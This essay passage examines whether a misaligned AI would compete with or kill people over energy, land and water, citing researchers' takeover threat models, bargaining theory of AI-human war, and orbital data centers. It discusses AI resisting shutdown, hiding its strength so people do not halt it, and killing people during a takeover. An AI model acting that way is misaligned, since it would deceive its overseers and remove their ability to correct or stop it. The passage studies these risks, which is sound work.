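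Steady exponential growth would reach the limits of the planet within decades or a century, so it is hard to assume that Earth will always have plenty for both people and machines. This calculation is not a forecast, because growth usually slows when something runs short, and transformers, turbines and chips are already scarce. The same calculation applies to an aligned AI, a misaligned one and a company that keeps expanding.

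People would also be in trouble long before the last doubling. After about eight and a half doublings, data centers would use as much energy as humanity does today. After fourteen or fifteen, they would use energy equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If that energy came from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would warm the planet by about two-thirds as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat, since the surface they cover would have absorbed much of the same sunlight, but they would need large areas of land or sea.

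### Is there enough in space to leave Earth alone?

The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much light as reaches Earth. An AI that could build solar collectors throughout the solar system could leave Earth all its sunlight and lose about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. In replies to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He points out that people spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things they care little about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

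Living things would also be a small source of energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that an average square meter of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in plants and other biomass. Burning all of that biomass would yield about as much energy as the same spot receives from the Sun in ten days. All the biomass on land contains about as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in a day and a half.

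Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could take both Earth and space, so long as Earth's resources were worth more to it than the resources it used to collect them. This is correct for a completely indifferent AI. But it also means that a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them, if the AI would give up as little by sparing them as Christiano thinks.

Soares doubts that developers could reliably give an AI even this slight preference. He thinks doing so would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, because an AI that cared about "something like people" might replace us with a version it preferred. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilization that created it. Neither has much evidence, since nobody has observed the values of a superintelligence.

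Space is also less useful to an AI that hasn't left Earth yet. Its first factories, rockets and solar panels would have to be made from materials on Earth, and the fastest way to build them might ruin the climate or farmland people depend on. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by something like a month. That delay would be trivial to an AI that plans to use the Sun's energy for billions of years, but it could be decisive if the AI is racing another one. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

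The other reply to the argument from space is that people could be dangerous to an AI even if they owned nothing it wanted. They might switch it off or build a competitor. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that a superintelligence could assign several AI guards to every person. If so, people would be in most danger from a weaker AI that could attack them but couldn't easily keep them under control. Christiano similarly says that AI systems might threaten or kill people during a takeover because they had no gentler way to win.

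Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. Another commenter first put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people if it took over at 50 percent, then lowered it to around 20 percent. These are personal guesses, but they show that people who take AI takeover seriously disagree about whether it would mean extinction.

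### An AI that still needs people

Today's AI depends on people for nearly everything. Miners dig the copper, engineers maintain the power plants, and workers in a few countries make the chips and the machines that make them. An AI that killed these people would soon lose its electricity and could not replace broken equipment. Sharing a supply chain with people therefore gives even a misaligned AI a reason to keep many of them alive, which is the opposite of what the warning about overlap would suggest.

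Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines how long this protection could last. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people. If the AI doesn't care about people, it would give them at most a share of 1 − θ of the resources in exchange for their help.

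Suppose AI lets people produce ten times as much from the same resources, so they need only a tenth of those resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce only 60 percent as much without people, it would give up at most 40 percent of the resources to keep their help. If it could produce 95 percent as much, it would give up at most 5 percent, half of what people need. If it could produce just as much without them, it would give them nothing.

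If the AI had all the bargaining power, it might also pay people only enough to keep them working, even if it could afford much more. M23 needed the miners at Rubaya and paid them more, but it also ruled them by force. People the AI can replace would gain little from its dependence on human workers. In Mohseni's model, a group gains bargaining power only if it controls something the AI can't get from anyone else, as the engineers in an advanced chip factory might.

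Robots that could run mines, power plants and chip factories might make people dispensable to an AI, much as mitochondria became dispensable to the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*. Almost all complex cells rely on these small structures to help supply them with energy, but *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do a job it had needed them for.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. New kinds of work might keep people useful. People would also have some protection if they could still seriously set back an AI that mistreated them. Without either form of protection, their safety would depend on the AI's values.

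Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything they had. He thinks this is unlikely for an AI whose goals have no upper limit. Such an AI could take land and energy without starting a war, by legally outbidding people for them.

### Air and water that machines can do without

AI systems can also be dangerous because they don't need the same things people do. In a 2021 essay on how AI could go wrong without any single system planning it, the researcher Andrew Critch described a future economy of automated companies that mostly trade with one another. As they come to rely less on people, they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air, without necessarily intending to kill anyone.

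If machines needed the same resources as people, they would have a reason to protect them. Google agreed to pay for wells and storage tanks in The Dalles partly because its own data centers use the city's water. The machines running a fully automated factory that didn't need clean water would have no such reason to limit what it released into the river. When a waste dam failed at a copper mine in Zambia, pollution, rather than the mine's own water use, cut off the supply to the people of Kitwe.

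Pollution can deprive people of something the polluter never wanted. Christiano considers the side effects of rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The risk would be greatest if machines grew quickly and nobody could make their owners, or the machines themselves, pay for the damage.

Machines may depend on clean surroundings more than Critch's story suggests, because chip factories need extremely pure water and air, and dust and corrosion damage electronics. But factories can purify what they use and leave everything outside dirty. Governments already use laws and fines to give companies a reason to protect air and water they don't need themselves, and the danger Critch describes depends on those rules failing.

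### Why two sides might fight when a deal would be better

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments go to war. War destroys things, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each of them roughly what it would expect to win by fighting. According to the blog post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, his two main answers are that governments have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, and that they can't always trust one another to keep a deal.

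In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with humanity's. He thinks bargaining theory is of little use for a far stronger AI, because people don't bargain with the ants they step on.

Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 100. If they go to war, the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, the winner takes all the resources, and each side suffers damage worth 10. The AI can expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, while people can expect 10 − 10 = 0. Any peaceful deal that gives the AI between 80 and 100, and people the rest, would leave neither side worse off than war.

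Now suppose that people wrongly think their chances are even. They expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting and refuse to accept less.

| Beliefs about the AI's chance of winning | Least the AI accepts | Least people accept | Left over from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides say 90% | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| The AI says 90%, people say 50% | 80 | 40 | −20 |

In the second row, no division of the resources satisfies both sides. With these costs, a deal is impossible whenever the AI rates its own chances more than 20 percentage points higher than people do.

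Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common. Tests of AI are a poor guide to how it would perform in a war, and there are no past wars between people and AI to learn from. An AI could exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. In Mohseni's model, a highly capable AI, even an aligned one, may instead hide its strength so that people don't stop its development. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that smarter AI might not solve these problems, because they come from incentives to keep information secret rather than a lack of ability.

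War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the AI has an even chance of winning today but will have a 90 percent chance next year. People can expect 40 from fighting now. If they wait, the AI will be able to limit them to 20 or less. The AI could promise them 45 next year, which would leave both sides better off than a war today. But nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger, so people might attack first.

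Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from gaining a powerful weapon. He recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would make a sudden change in the balance of power less likely. Mohseni recommends creating ways to hold AI to its promises while people can still halt AI development.

Input overlap matters here only because it affects the size of the prize. Suppose the two sides needed so few of the same things that the prize was worth 20, and each still lost 10 by going to war. A deal would then be possible however badly they misjudged their odds of winning, so lower overlap would make war less likely. But in Goldstein's version, war destroys a share of the prize rather than a fixed amount. If it destroys 20 percent, a deal becomes impossible when the sides' estimates of their odds differ by more than 25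 percentage points, whether the prize is worth 20 or 100.

Goldstein thinks people and AI could also fight over issues unrelated to land or energy, such as whether people may switch the AI off or whether it may improve itself. Compromise is difficult because conceding either point would change the balance of power. Even an AI that needed nothing people use would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

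Peace wouldn't guarantee that people had enough, either. In the original example, a deal that gave the AI 99 and people 1 would be better for both than war. If people had held all 100 before and needed 10 to feed themselves, many would go hungry without any fighting. Mohseni makes this point against studies that cover only whether people and AI would go to war.

### Data centers in orbit

Moving AI into space would be the most direct way to stop it from competing with people for electricity, water and land. Plans are at an early stage. The startup Starcloud sent an Nvidia H100 processor into orbit in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers.

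If each of those satellites supplied 100 kilowatts, a million would supply 100 gigawatts, nearly twice what the world's data centers together used on average in 2025. But a request to launch a million satellites is weak evidence that anyone will build them, just as Britain's connection queue is a poor guide to how many data centers will open there.

In a suitable orbit, solar panels get sunlight almost all the time. Cooling is harder than on the ground because satellites have no air or water to carry heat away and have to radiate it into space. At typical efficiencies, a 100-megawatt orbital data center would need about 80 acres of solar panels and 20 acres of radiators. Operators would have to launch all of this equipment and replace it when it failed.

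Orbital data centers would relieve several of the pressures that AI puts on people. They would not raise PJM's capacity price, delay homes in west London, use water from Dog River or disturb neighbors with noise. They would still need chips and memory, so they would not help someone who can't afford a phone because of the memory shortage. Governments would have the same reasons to restrict exports of AI processors and to worry about Taiwan. Useful orbits can also become crowded, which would make data centers compete with the satellites people use for weather forecasts and navigation.

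A misaligned AI in orbit would still depend on people to build and launch replacement parts, and people on the ground could still try to switch it off. Growiec and colleagues make an exemption for an AI economy in space, which would fit a much later stage, when robots could mine asteroids and make chips there. By then, AI would need little from Earth, but it would also have lost a practical reason to keep people alive.

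An AI that people could no longer reach might face less of a threat from them and so have less reason to attack. But getting to that point could be dangerous, because a government that expected to lose its ability to switch off an AI might act before the AI left Earth.
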